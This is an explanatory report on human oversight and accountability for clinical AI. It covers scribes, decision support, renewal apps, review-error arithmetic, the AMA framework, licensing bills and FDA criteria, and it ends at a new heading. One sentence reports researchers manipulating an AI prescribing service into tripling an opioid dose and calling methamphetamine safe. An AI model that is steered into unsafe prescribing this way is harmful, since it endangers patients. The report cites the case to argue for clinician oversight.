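# Human oversight and accountability for autonomous clinical AI: health apps, decision support and visit summaries

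## How clinical AI tools work and what human oversight of them means

Human oversight of clinical artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the ways people check, correct or stop software that affects patient care. This software takes three main forms. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, clinical decision support gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, and a patient-facing health app gives advice or services directly to the patient. According to the American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 81 percent of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023, most commonly to summarise medical research and document care.

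A hypothetical patient shows how the tools differ. She is 62, takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure, and has come with her husband for a follow-up visit. Lisinopril widens the blood vessels, but it can also raise blood potassium and, rarely, cause dangerous swelling of the face and throat. Whoever renews or changes it therefore needs to know about her blood tests, her other medicines and any new symptoms.

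### The ambient scribe

The scribe starts with a microphone, typically in a phone, tablet or laptop. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes what follows as a chain. The device measures the microphone's signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers, speech-recognition software converts the numbers into a transcript, and a language model converts the transcript into a draft note. Each stage works only on the output of the stage before it, so no stage after the microphone has access to the visit itself.

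The recording therefore misses anything nobody says aloud. If the doctor silently reads 152/94 from the blood-pressure cuff, or sees that the patient's ankles are swollen and does not mention it, the recording contains neither finding. Only someone who was in the room can notice the gap, which in practice means the doctor, or the patient if she later reads her note.

Speech recognition selects the words that best fit a stretch of sound, and often more than one wording fits. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, sort the resulting errors into deletions, substitutions and additions, and treat words assigned to the wrong speaker as a separate category. Any of these errors could alter this patient's treatment. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry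 and wider healthcare, cite a system that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. They also report that recognition software frequently drops or mistakes sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". When the doctor asks whether the patient feels dizzy on standing, "uh-uh" may be her whole answer.

The software could also mistake her husband's medical history for hers, for example if he mentions his own minor stroke. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used a commercial scribe at the University of California, Irvine. Some had found other people's medical details in a patient's draft, and in one case the software had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. The doctor could catch such an error from memory. Anyone who listens to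 the recording could catch it too, but some products don't keep the recording.

The language model then writes the note a few words at a time, predicting a likely continuation at each step from the transcript, instructions about the note's format, and patterns in its training text. Two errors at this stage are commonly called hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination is content in an AI output that nothing in the input supports, such as "no ankle swelling" when nobody mentioned ankles. An omission is clinically relevant information in the input that is missing from the output. For example, a patient says she takes ibuprofen for her knee, and the draft leaves this out even though ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of machine-written discharge instructions, defines hallucination in much the same way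 and excludes statements that follow logically from the source.

Both terms describe an output relative to its input, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. If the transcript already assigns the husband's stroke to the patient, a note that records her as having had a stroke matches the transcript but is wrong. The blood-pressure reading that no one said aloud is not an omission by this definition, because the software never received it. A reviewer who has only the transcript will miss both errors.

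Drafts also contain less obvious errors. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that a draft could state a firm diagnosis when they had said "possibly", and that drafts sometimes kept a patient's first account after she had corrected it. If this patient first says that she takes 20 mg and then corrects herself, the transcript contains both doses and the draft may keep the wrong one.

In the last stage, the clinician edits the draft and signs it. O'Kane and colleagues describe this as a change of role from author to editor. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the clinician has to remember what belongs in the note and a fluent draft gives little reason to search for gaps. Even a carefully edited note can end up in the wrong patient's file, since many products require the clinician to copy the text into the electronic record. Checking the name and date of birth before pasting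 would catch this mistake; otherwise, it is left for the next person who opens the file to find.

### Clinical decision support

The same doctor now has to decide whether to change the treatment. A laboratory analyser supplies a potassium level, which the doctor interprets. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that decision support also supplies the interpretation, as suggestions and risk estimates that enter directly into the doctor's deliberation. How an error in this advice could be discovered depends on how the software produced it.

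The oldest method is the fixed rule, such as one that displays a warning, usually in a box on the screen, when a doctor orders a potassium supplement for a patient who takes lisinopril. The rule's accuracy depends on its wording and on the medication list it searches. If another clinic prescribed the lisinopril and the list does not include it, no warning appears, and the doctor sees the same screen as when the combination is safe. The doctor could still find the problem by asking the patient what she takes, and the pharmacist may find it when dispensing.

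To build a predictive score, developers use the records of many past patients to derive a formula that turns details such as age, blood pressure and kidney function into the probability of an event, here a stroke or heart attack within ten years. The number may appear in the chart before the visit starts, or trigger an alert once it passes a threshold set by the hospital. The doctor can spot a wrong input, such as the husband's stroke, but can't tell from one patient that the formula fits the local population badly, because a risk of 12 percent is compatible with a stroke and with no stroke. To detect a poor fit, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients. Sánchez cites a sepsis score in hospital use that outside researchers found to separate patients with and without sepsis poorly. Its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and routine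 use had not exposed the weakness. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, mention a type of model that can return "I don't know" when its training data do not adequately represent the case.

A doctor using a language model that retrieves literature might enter a patient's age, drug and blood pressure and ask what to add. The software searches a collection of guidelines and papers and passes the closest matches, with the question, to the model, which generates an answer with references. The search may return a superseded guideline or one for a different group of patients, and the model may misstate a passage or invent a reference. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists false citations as one of seven types of medical hallucination, in a scheme that also covers outdated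 facts and unsafe recommendations. Under the narrower definition given earlier, an answer that accurately repeats an obsolete guideline is wrong but is not a hallucination. The doctor is best placed to notice any of these errors, but only by opening the cited source.

### The patient-facing app

Three months later the patient's tablets are running out, and she opens an app to renew them. Designs vary, but to do this safely the app has to confirm her identity, ask her questions, check her record, apply safety rules, and then either answer her request or pass her to a clinician.

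The identity check can match her to the wrong record, or accept her husband on her phone. She could notice the mistake if the app displays the name, date of birth and medicine it found, and the pharmacist has another chance to catch it when she collects the tablets. Age matters too. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that five lawsuits over chatbots and minors' mental health crises were settled in January 2026. Families alleged that the products lacked verified age checks and clinical escalation protocols.

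The interview covers symptoms, new medicines and recent blood-pressure readings. It fails when the app leaves out a question or misclassifies an answer. Suppose the patient types that her lips have been "a bit puffy" since the weekend. A doctor would suspect the dangerous swelling that lisinopril can cause, but the patient may not know that it matters. No clinician is present, so if the app misses the symptom too, only someone who reads the transcript could notice it, perhaps too late.

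Next the app retrieves her medication list and blood results, which may be old or incomplete, and a language model may summarise them. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on such summaries. Their feedback was mostly positive, but when they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". Those physicians could check the summary against the chart, but an app may use a summary in its next step without anyone reading it.

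The app then uses its safety rules to check the information it has gathered, such as whether there is a potassium result from the past year, whether blood pressure is below a set limit, and whether there is any facial swelling. A rule may be missing, its limit may be too generous, or it may work correctly on false information. The patient cannot see the rules, so the clinicians and engineers who write and test them are responsible for noticing a bad one, as is whoever later audits the results.

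Finally, the app renews the prescription or escalates the case, transferring it to a human clinician. Poursoltan and colleagues observe that nobody can feasibly review every reply in advance when no member of the clinical team is in the conversation, so much depends on whether the software identifies the cases that need a person. A clinician can correct the app's handling of an escalated case, but staff will find the cases it wrongly kept only if they also read conversations that it did not escalate.

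### Human in the loop, human on the loop and full autonomy

The levels of human involvement differ in whether a person acts before the output takes effect. The renewal of the patient's lisinopril could work in any of three ways.

| Arrangement | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A clinician approves or refuses it | The pharmacy acts on the clinician's decision |
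| Human on the loop | Nobody approves it | A clinician watches, reviews all cases or a sample, and can intervene |
| Full autonomy | Nobody approves it | Staff handle the cases that the app escalates and monitor overall results |

These match the working definitions of Poursoltan and colleagues, who add a preliminary stage called silent deployment, in which the software runs and logs its outputs but nobody sees or uses them in care. By "human" they mean health-system staff. A patient has to swallow the tablet before a renewal affects her body, but she is not in a position to check the decision, and taking the tablet does not count as oversight. Autonomous clinical AI covers the two lower rows, because no clinician approves the individual case in either. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal is an example of a health service moving between rows.

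Reviewing an AI's decision after it is made is most useful while someone can still reverse it. A clinician who reviews a prescription renewal the same afternoon can cancel it before the patient collects her tablets. But if the app has told her that puffy lips can wait until Monday, a review on Monday is too late to correct that advice before she follows it.

One product can require human approval for some functions and not for others. An app might answer general questions about salt without approval but send every dose change to a doctor to approve. A scribe has a human in the loop as long as a clinician must sign its notes, and so does decision support that only advises. There is no human in the loop when software automatically sends a patient an appointment based on a risk score.

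Suppliers' labels are an unreliable guide to how clinical AI tools work and how people oversee them. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found no standard terminology, although most authors distinguish systems that require human participation from those where human monitoring is optional. The American Medical Association's billing codes instead class AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous by how much of the clinical work the algorithm performs, as National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* explains. This is separate from whether a human must approve the result, since software could do the entire analysis of a heart tracing and still wait for a cardiologist's approval. More autonomy is not necessarily progress, and Poursoltan and colleagues expect that keeping a human in the loop will be the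 right permanent arrangement for many uses.

### Accountability, liability and the signature

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is legal responsibility to compensate for harm. If a doctor signs a note with the wrong dose and a pharmacist catches the mistake before it harms the patient, there is no harm to compensate, but the doctor still owes an explanation. Accountability and liability can also fall on different parties. In many legal systems, an employer pays damages for an employee's error even if no manager knew about it.

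According to Sánchez, an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for their advice, while accountability for algorithmic advice is spread across the developer (the organisation that builds the tool), the deployer (the one that puts it to use with patients) and the user. A non-binding framework that the American Medical Association released in October 2026 offers one way to divide it. As Kallur summarises the framework in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Under that test, the doctor would share accountability for the wrong dose because they could have corrected it. So would a hospital that allowed a minute for checking each note, and a developer that knew its software confused numbers.

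A clinician's signature on an AI-drafted note records who signed it and when. Clinicians remain responsible for what they sign, as Kuhn stresses, but the signature does not show whether they compared the draft with the visit, read it quickly or did not read it. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. On average, these users said they checked 70 percent of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The figures are self-reported and mostly concern ChatGPT, not dedicated scribes, and some of the remaining outputs may have had a lighter reading. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a signed document has been verified.

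Edit counts alone do not show whether a clinician reviewed a draft carefully. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a clinician may sign a draft unchanged because it was accurate or because they did not look closely. O'Kane and colleagues warn that clinicians who defer to the software risk becoming "liability sinks", people who absorb the legal blame for its failures.

Such deference is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. The concept grew largely out of aviation research. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, recounts that autopilots had not put an end to crashes, partly because of complacency among the people who relied on them. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking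 and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. A doctor who orders potassium for the patient on lisinopril because no warning appeared has made an omission error. The term here refers to the doctor's lapse, not to a gap in an AI-drafted note.

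## Deciding how much a tool may do without a human

For each tool and each task, somebody has to decide whether a clinician must approve the output before it takes effect. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework that sets out a procedure for making this decision for agentic AI, software that can carry out several steps of a task by itself. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, points out that an error by such software can do significant harm before a clinician can intervene. The AMA's central principle, as Kallur quotes it, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Software can therefore gain authority as good results accumulate, and lose it if its performance, the risks or the technology changes.

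### The AMA's procedure applied to two tools

The procedure has four steps. First, the clinic identifies the software's function, including its task, intended use, patients and setting. Second, it examines the evidence that the software can perform this function for those patients, and considers the consequences of failure. This examination should be more rigorous when the consequences are more serious. Third, the clinic defines what the software may do and what oversight it needs. Fourth, it assigns responsibility for the risks and outcomes. The AMA recommends repeating the second and third steps frequently as monitoring produces new evidence.

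Here is how a clinic might fill in the steps for an ambient scribe and for an app that renews blood-pressure prescriptions. The entries are illustrations, not AMA recommendations.

| Step | Scribe that drafts visit notes | App that renews prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Draft a note from the recording of an adult's clinic visit | Renew an existing blood-pressure medicine at the same dose |
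| Evidence | How often drafts contain a false statement or omit something relevant, among this clinic's patients and languages | How often clinicians judge a renewal wrong, and how often the app fails to escalate an unsafe case |
| Risk | A wrong fact stays in the record and misleads a later clinician | A patient keeps taking a medicine that she should have stopped |
| Authority | Write drafts, but not file notes or place orders | Propose renewals at first; later, issue them in defined low-risk cases |
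| Oversight | The clinician who saw the patient edits and signs | A clinician approves every renewal at first, then reviews them afterwards |
| Accountability | The clinician for the signed note, the clinic for allowing time to check it, the developer for faults in the software | A named physician for the renewal rules, the clinic for monitoring, the developer for faults in the software |

The clinic needs to describe the function narrowly because products change. If the scribe's developer adds a feature that suggests blood tests or queues up orders, the clinic has a new function to assess, and evidence about the accuracy of notes is of little use in assessing it.

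The amount of evidence needed rises steeply as the tolerable failure rate falls. Suppose clinicians check 300 of the app's renewals and find none unsafe. By a standard statistical approximation, the upper 95 percent confidence limit after n cases without a failure is about 3/n, so the true rate of unsafe renewals could still be as high as 1 percent. To show that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 is unsafe, the clinic would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

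The doctor who edits an AI scribe's draft was at the visit, whereas a doctor who approves a renewal may have only the record and the transcript that the software already used. Doctors would therefore probably catch a smaller share of the errors in renewals than in drafts, even if both tools had the same approval requirement.

Kallur's summary gives no threshold at which a clinic can stop requiring approval. The decision depends largely on whether a clinician's approval improves the software's results, and people who have studied this question disagree.

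### The claim that AI alone will do better

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI. The claim covers only "cognitive medical functions", and the viewpoint names five: eliciting relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It argues that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at all five, and predicts that the gap will widen because the software is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose their skills.

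They therefore argue that if software is consistently more accurate than the physician who checks it, many of the physician's changes will replace a right answer with a wrong one. A human in or on the loop would then be likely "to worsen rather than improve AI performance". A synopsis of the viewpoint, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), adds that clinicians are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model. The viewpoint is partly an argument against the physician Robert Wachter, who expects AI-aided physicians to provide the highest tier of care and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class".

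Two of the viewpoint's authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which uses AI to provide care, and Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Their co-authors, including Ezekiel Emanuel, work on medical ethics and health policy at the University of Pennsylvania. The viewpoint is also largely a forecast. TechTarget reports that its authors expect AI to be ready for real-world cognitive tasks in "maybe many" workflows by 2030. Southwick's (2026) interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* lists regulatory clearance, responsibility for malpractice and payment as still underdeveloped.

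The evidence behind the forecast is substantial, but most of it comes from tests outside ordinary care. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies in which AMIE, Google's conversational system, outperformed physicians in simulated examinations and OpenAI's o3 model had the highest rate of correct diagnoses in complex cases. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes a language model that outperformed physicians on several tasks, some of which used real emergency-room data. According to that article's headline, the results warrant clinical testing, which is a weaker claim than saying hospitals can let the model treat patients.

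### The Goh trial and its successors

In an influential early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians alone, physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone on the same written cases, adapted from real patients. They recruited 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine and gave them an hour to work through up to six cases. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half to use the usual sources only. Graders who did not know which group had written an answer scored the proposed diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since replaced it several times, so the trial's scores are a poor guide to current software.

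Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases with a prompt they had written for the purpose, its median score was 92 percent. Physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to the model, although it could have produced better answers than theirs.

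The physicians could ask GPT-4 questions, but they did not receive its complete answer to approve or correct, unlike a doctor reviewing an AI scribe's draft. The result therefore does not show that review makes AI worse. Some of the gap may also reflect the researchers' skill at writing prompts. The graders awarded points for reasoning as well as for the diagnosis, so a score of 92 percent does not mean that GPT-4 was wrong about 8 percent of patients.

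Later trials found better results for clinicians working with AI. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) describes a trial of 70 clinicians using a version of the software built to compare its assessment with theirs and point out disagreements. The clinicians averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when it gave its opinion second, and 75 percent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from either combination.

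So a better-designed collaboration can close most of the gap, but physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of these trials. Research outside medicine has found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the software, and worse than the software alone when people were less accurate.

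The main reason to hesitate is that written cases omit much of medical work. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which includes the 2024 trial in a table of comparisons, cautions that most such studies use simulated vignettes and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, likens these vignettes to licensing examinations, which isolate complex reasoning but do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice. In practice, a patient such as the one with the puffy lips has to mention the relevant facts that a vignette already includes.

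### When review reduces error

A short calculation shows how a reviewer can improve one tool and harm another. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong outputs, and spoils a share h of the correct ones by changing them for the worse. After review, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed plus the correct ones that the reviewer spoiled:

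error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)h

Review helps only if this is less than e. Subtracting e(1 − d) from both sides leaves (1 − e)h < ed, meaning that the reviewer must correct more outputs than they spoil. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

e > h / (d + h)

As an illustration, a reviewer who corrects 40 percent of errors and spoils 2 percent of correct outputs reduces errors only if the tool's error rate is above 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8 percent. If the renewal app is wrong in 10 percent of cases, 100 of every 1,000 renewals are wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of them and spoils 18 of the 900 correct ones, which leaves 78 errors and lowers the rate to 7.8 percent. If a better app is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, the same reviewer corrects 8 of the 20 errors but spoils about 20 of the 980 correct renewals. That leaves about 32 errors, so review raises the error rate to about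 3.2 percent.

This is the JAMA viewpoint's argument in numerical form. As the AI's own error rate approaches zero, the error rate after review approaches h, so a reviewer who spoils 2 percent of correct outputs would give even perfect software a 2 percent error rate. If the reviewer spoiled only 0.5 percent, the break-even point would fall to about 1.2 percent, and review would improve the better app. A clinic might achieve this by asking reviewers to give a reason for each change or to consult a colleague before overruling the software.

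Reviewing only some cases can leave fewer errors than reviewing all or none. Suppose the better app marks 100 of its 1,000 renewals as doubtful, and these contain 15 of its 20 errors. A reviewer who checks only the doubtful cases corrects 6 errors and spoils about 2 correct renewals, so about 16 errors remain, compared with 20 without review and 32 with full review. The gain depends on how well the app's marking picks out its errors. If it marked 100 cases at random, they would contain about 2 errors, and checking them would add slightly more errors than it removed.

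A clinic can estimate e during silent deployment by asking clinicians to judge a sample of outputs. To estimate d and h, it needs other clinicians to compare outputs before and after review. The Goh trial provides no estimate of e, d or h, because it scored reasoning and its participants were not reviewers.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, but their harms can differ. An approving doctor might correct a renewal for a patient with facial swelling, but needlessly ask a healthy patient to book a blood test before another renewal. If each error corrected would have caused ten times as much harm as each error introduced, the reviewer of the better app prevents 80 units of harm and causes about 20, even though the number of errors goes up. If k is the ratio of the first harm to the second, review reduces total harm when e is greater than h/(kd + h). With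 k at 10 and the earlier values, the break-even point falls from 4.8 percent to 0.5 percent. The ratio can also be a reason to let the software act without review, for example if reviewers tend to stop medicines that patients badly need.

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of patients. An app with an overall error rate of 2 percent could be wrong for 10 percent of patients with kidney disease. A clinic should then keep human approval for those patients and might drop it for the rest. When only one case in a thousand contains an error, d is unlikely to stay at 40 percent, because reviewers get little practice at spotting such errors and automation bias may make them look less carefully. The loss of skill that the viewpoint predicts would also lower d. The viewpoint treats that loss as a reason to remove the reviewer, but a hospital that may need its doctors when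 the software fails could equally treat it as a reason to keep them in practice.

People can deliberately make a tool fail. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), by an emergency physician, recounts that researchers manipulated an AI prescribing service into tripling an opioid dose and labelling methamphetamine as safe. An error rate measured among ordinary patients does not measure what happens when someone sets out to deceive the software. A clinician who would never approve such a prescription may therefore be worth having even if they rarely improve a routine one.

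The formula also assumes that every case has a correct answer. If lisinopril gives the 62-year-old patient a cough, whether to renew it depends partly on how much the cough bothers her and what she thinks of the alternatives. Finally, the formula assumes that the reviewer's only purpose is to catch errors. But a doctor who approves a renewal also takes responsibility for it, and can explain the decision to the patient if it turns out badly.

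### The case for keeping clinicians

The AMA relies heavily on these last two considerations. John Whyte, its chief executive, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop", and doubts that a person with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. In a framework released with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, the AMA expects individual tasks to change but holds that physicians' main responsibilities will not. TechTarget's summary of these responsibilities includes maintaining patients' trust, weighing competing risks, and making decisions that reflect each patient's goals. Whyte's reply to the JAMA viewpoint is that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

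Sumant Ranji, a physician, offers a different reason for caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He draws on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement, starting with Donabedian's triad, which divides quality of care into structure, process and outcome. The five tasks in the viewpoint are all processes. Choosing the right drug for high blood pressure helps only if the patient can afford it, takes it and returns when something goes wrong, and a test of prescribing accuracy measures none of these.

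Neither argument shows that a doctor must approve every output. A physician could discuss goals with the patient once a year and leave the renewals in between to software. The AMA's October principle appears to allow this if the evidence is good enough, and Whyte's words "as it is today" may be how the AMA reconciles the two positions. The AMA is firmer about professional status. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine, and in the AMA's view AI cannot hold a physician's licence. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 asked it to write model laws that would bar AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care and stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

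The AMA also has an interest here, because it represents physicians, whose work and income autonomous software could reduce. But it applies similar standards to the AI that insurers use to deny care to its members' patients. Under policies from June 2026, the AMA wants insurers to disclose how these tools reached a decision, and Whyte said they should also disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed it.

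### AI or no care

Much of the debate about review compares AI with an available doctor. A physician writing in the Los Angeles Times argues that most Americans cannot choose between the two. In the emergency room, the physician treats people who have run out of an essential medicine and could not get a refill, and people whose urinary infection went untreated until it spread to the kidneys. Because of costs and shortages, the physician writes, Americans "are choosing between AI and nothing", and one in three already use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and direct their care. The physician discloses having recently joined a company that uses AI to widen access to medicine, and calls for serious, enforceable regulation.

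By this argument, a clinic should count the patients who have to wait because of a review requirement. Suppose its doctors can approve only 60 of every 100 renewal requests before the patients' tablets run out. Review may protect some of those 60 patients from an error, but the other 40 miss doses. If most of the 40 requests were straightforward, letting the app approve them could prevent more harm than it caused, even if a doctor would have made slightly fewer mistakes.

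The argument is weaker where care is already available. It doesn't justify letting a scribe file unsigned notes in a hospital, because the doctor is there and has seen the patient. Even the patients who most lack care may get little help from an app alone. A person who has not seen a doctor for two years probably has no recent potassium result, so an app with sensible safety rules would decline to renew her lisinopril and escalate the case, though there may be no clinician to take it. The app can help her only if someone also arranges the blood test, or if the clinic loosens the rule and accepts the risk. Access can also be widened without software. The article itself notes that in many parts of the world people can treat cold sores and yeast infections without a prescription.

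### Licensing AI as a provider

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, has turned the argument from access into a model law for US states. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), whose second version appeared on August 17, would license companies that operate clinical AI as a new type of healthcare provider, much as a state licenses a clinic. The institute argues that patients will use AI whatever legislators do, and the model law presents the real choice as one between unregulated use outside the health system and regulated use inside it. The institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* promotes the licence as a way to give investors legal certainty and create openings for startups, which could deploy highly autonomous products without waiting years for federal device clearance.

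The bill sorts software by role and by the patient's condition. Most software that only informs or advises needs no licence. "Supervised autonomous" software acts under a licensed human who can intervene (a human on the loop), and "fully autonomous" software needs no human supervision of each case. An app that renewed lisinopril would need a licence in either autonomous role. An app that only told the patient whether to keep taking it would not, though she might follow that advice as readily as she would collect a renewed prescription. The exemption for advice about chronic conditions includes advice given directly to patients.

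The bill exempts scribes that only assist with documentation and do not "materially influence" a patient's care. But it defines material influence as a reasonable likelihood that someone will rely on the software in a clinical decision, and doctors routinely rely on earlier notes. A court could therefore read the exemption so narrowly that the bill would cover many scribes.

A company would begin with a two-year provisional licence under state supervision, during which its AI would have to meet or exceed human safety benchmarks. Whether it did would depend largely on which clinicians it was compared with, because software could perform worse than a hospital specialist and still be safer than the overstretched clinic that a rural patient can reach. The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete, and would have to make a final decision within 90 days of receiving a complete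 one. The institute wants this deadline, which it calls a "shot clock", to prevent officials from blocking applications by ignoring them. The deadline would also leave officials little time to gather their own evidence, so they would base the first decision mainly on the company's data and would have to find any problems not shown in those data during the two-year period.

The company would need a bond and insurance equivalent to a physician's malpractice cover. During the provisional period, the bill limits damages for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering, and shields companies that substantially comply with its terms from some liability. The institute says companies would remain accountable for negligence. But the limits would apply when the state knew least about the software's safety, and a patient harmed in the first two years might recover less than one harmed later. Each company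 would also have to appoint a physician as medical director to oversee its clinical scope, safety protocols and rules for escalation. The bill thus keeps a physician responsible for the system without requiring one to approve each case.

Other provisions favour approval. According to the bill's summary, any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote of a new board, and regulators would presume an AI service permissible unless they identified a specific risk. But the bill's text makes the board advisory and leaves final decisions on licences to a state official. The text also says that oversight must not protect the economic interests of the traditional health professions, which seems aimed at groups such as the AMA. The bill's definition of a clinical AI service has already spread beyond the institute and appears in the same words in the *Clinical AI Services Act* from the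 American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators.

Academic proposals for licensing rely more on tests of competence. Bergman outlines one for Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examinations, then work under supervision in a clinic, as a newly qualified doctor does. Language models have been passing versions of the licensing examination since 2023, so the supervised period would probably exclude more products than the examinations. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) also proposes licensing. As Penn LDI summarises it, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the licence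 is restricted or the function is high-risk, and liability would move to the developer as the software gains autonomy. The AMA's policy would go further for defective products and make vendors liable instead of physicians, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

In November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, published a roadmap for clinical AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, it discusses staged adoption, continuous monitoring and a possible competency-based evaluation for certain AI-enabled medical devices. Passing such an evaluation would show that software can perform a task in general. The clinic would still have to find out how often the software makes mistakes with its own patients, and whether its own reviewers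 catch more errors than they introduce.

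## Finding out which legal rules on oversight apply

The law may require a clinician to act on a prescription renewal even when a clinic's own error rates suggest that an app could handle it without approval. Medical device law governs what a developer must show before selling the software. Other laws set out what a person must do when a hospital, insurer or doctor uses it. Software that falls outside device law can still be subject to a state's rules on review or disclosure.

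### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list the four criteria that the software must meet:

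1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

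Software that meets all four is not a device, so its developer does not need FDA's permission to sell it and does not have to show FDA how often it is wrong.

The first two criteria concern the data the software uses. FDA treats a potassium result in the patient's record as medical information, but software that works out the potassium level from an analyser's electrical signal is a device. A blood-pressure reading from a clinic visit is also medical information, whereas hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings count as a pattern. FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions, so the warning that appears when a doctor orders potassium for a patient on lisinopril would normally be exempt, provided the doctor can see what it is based on.

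One product can contain both exempt and regulated functions, according to the FDA text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). For example, if a developer adds a list of possible diagnoses to a scribe, that feature has to meet the four criteria on its own.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

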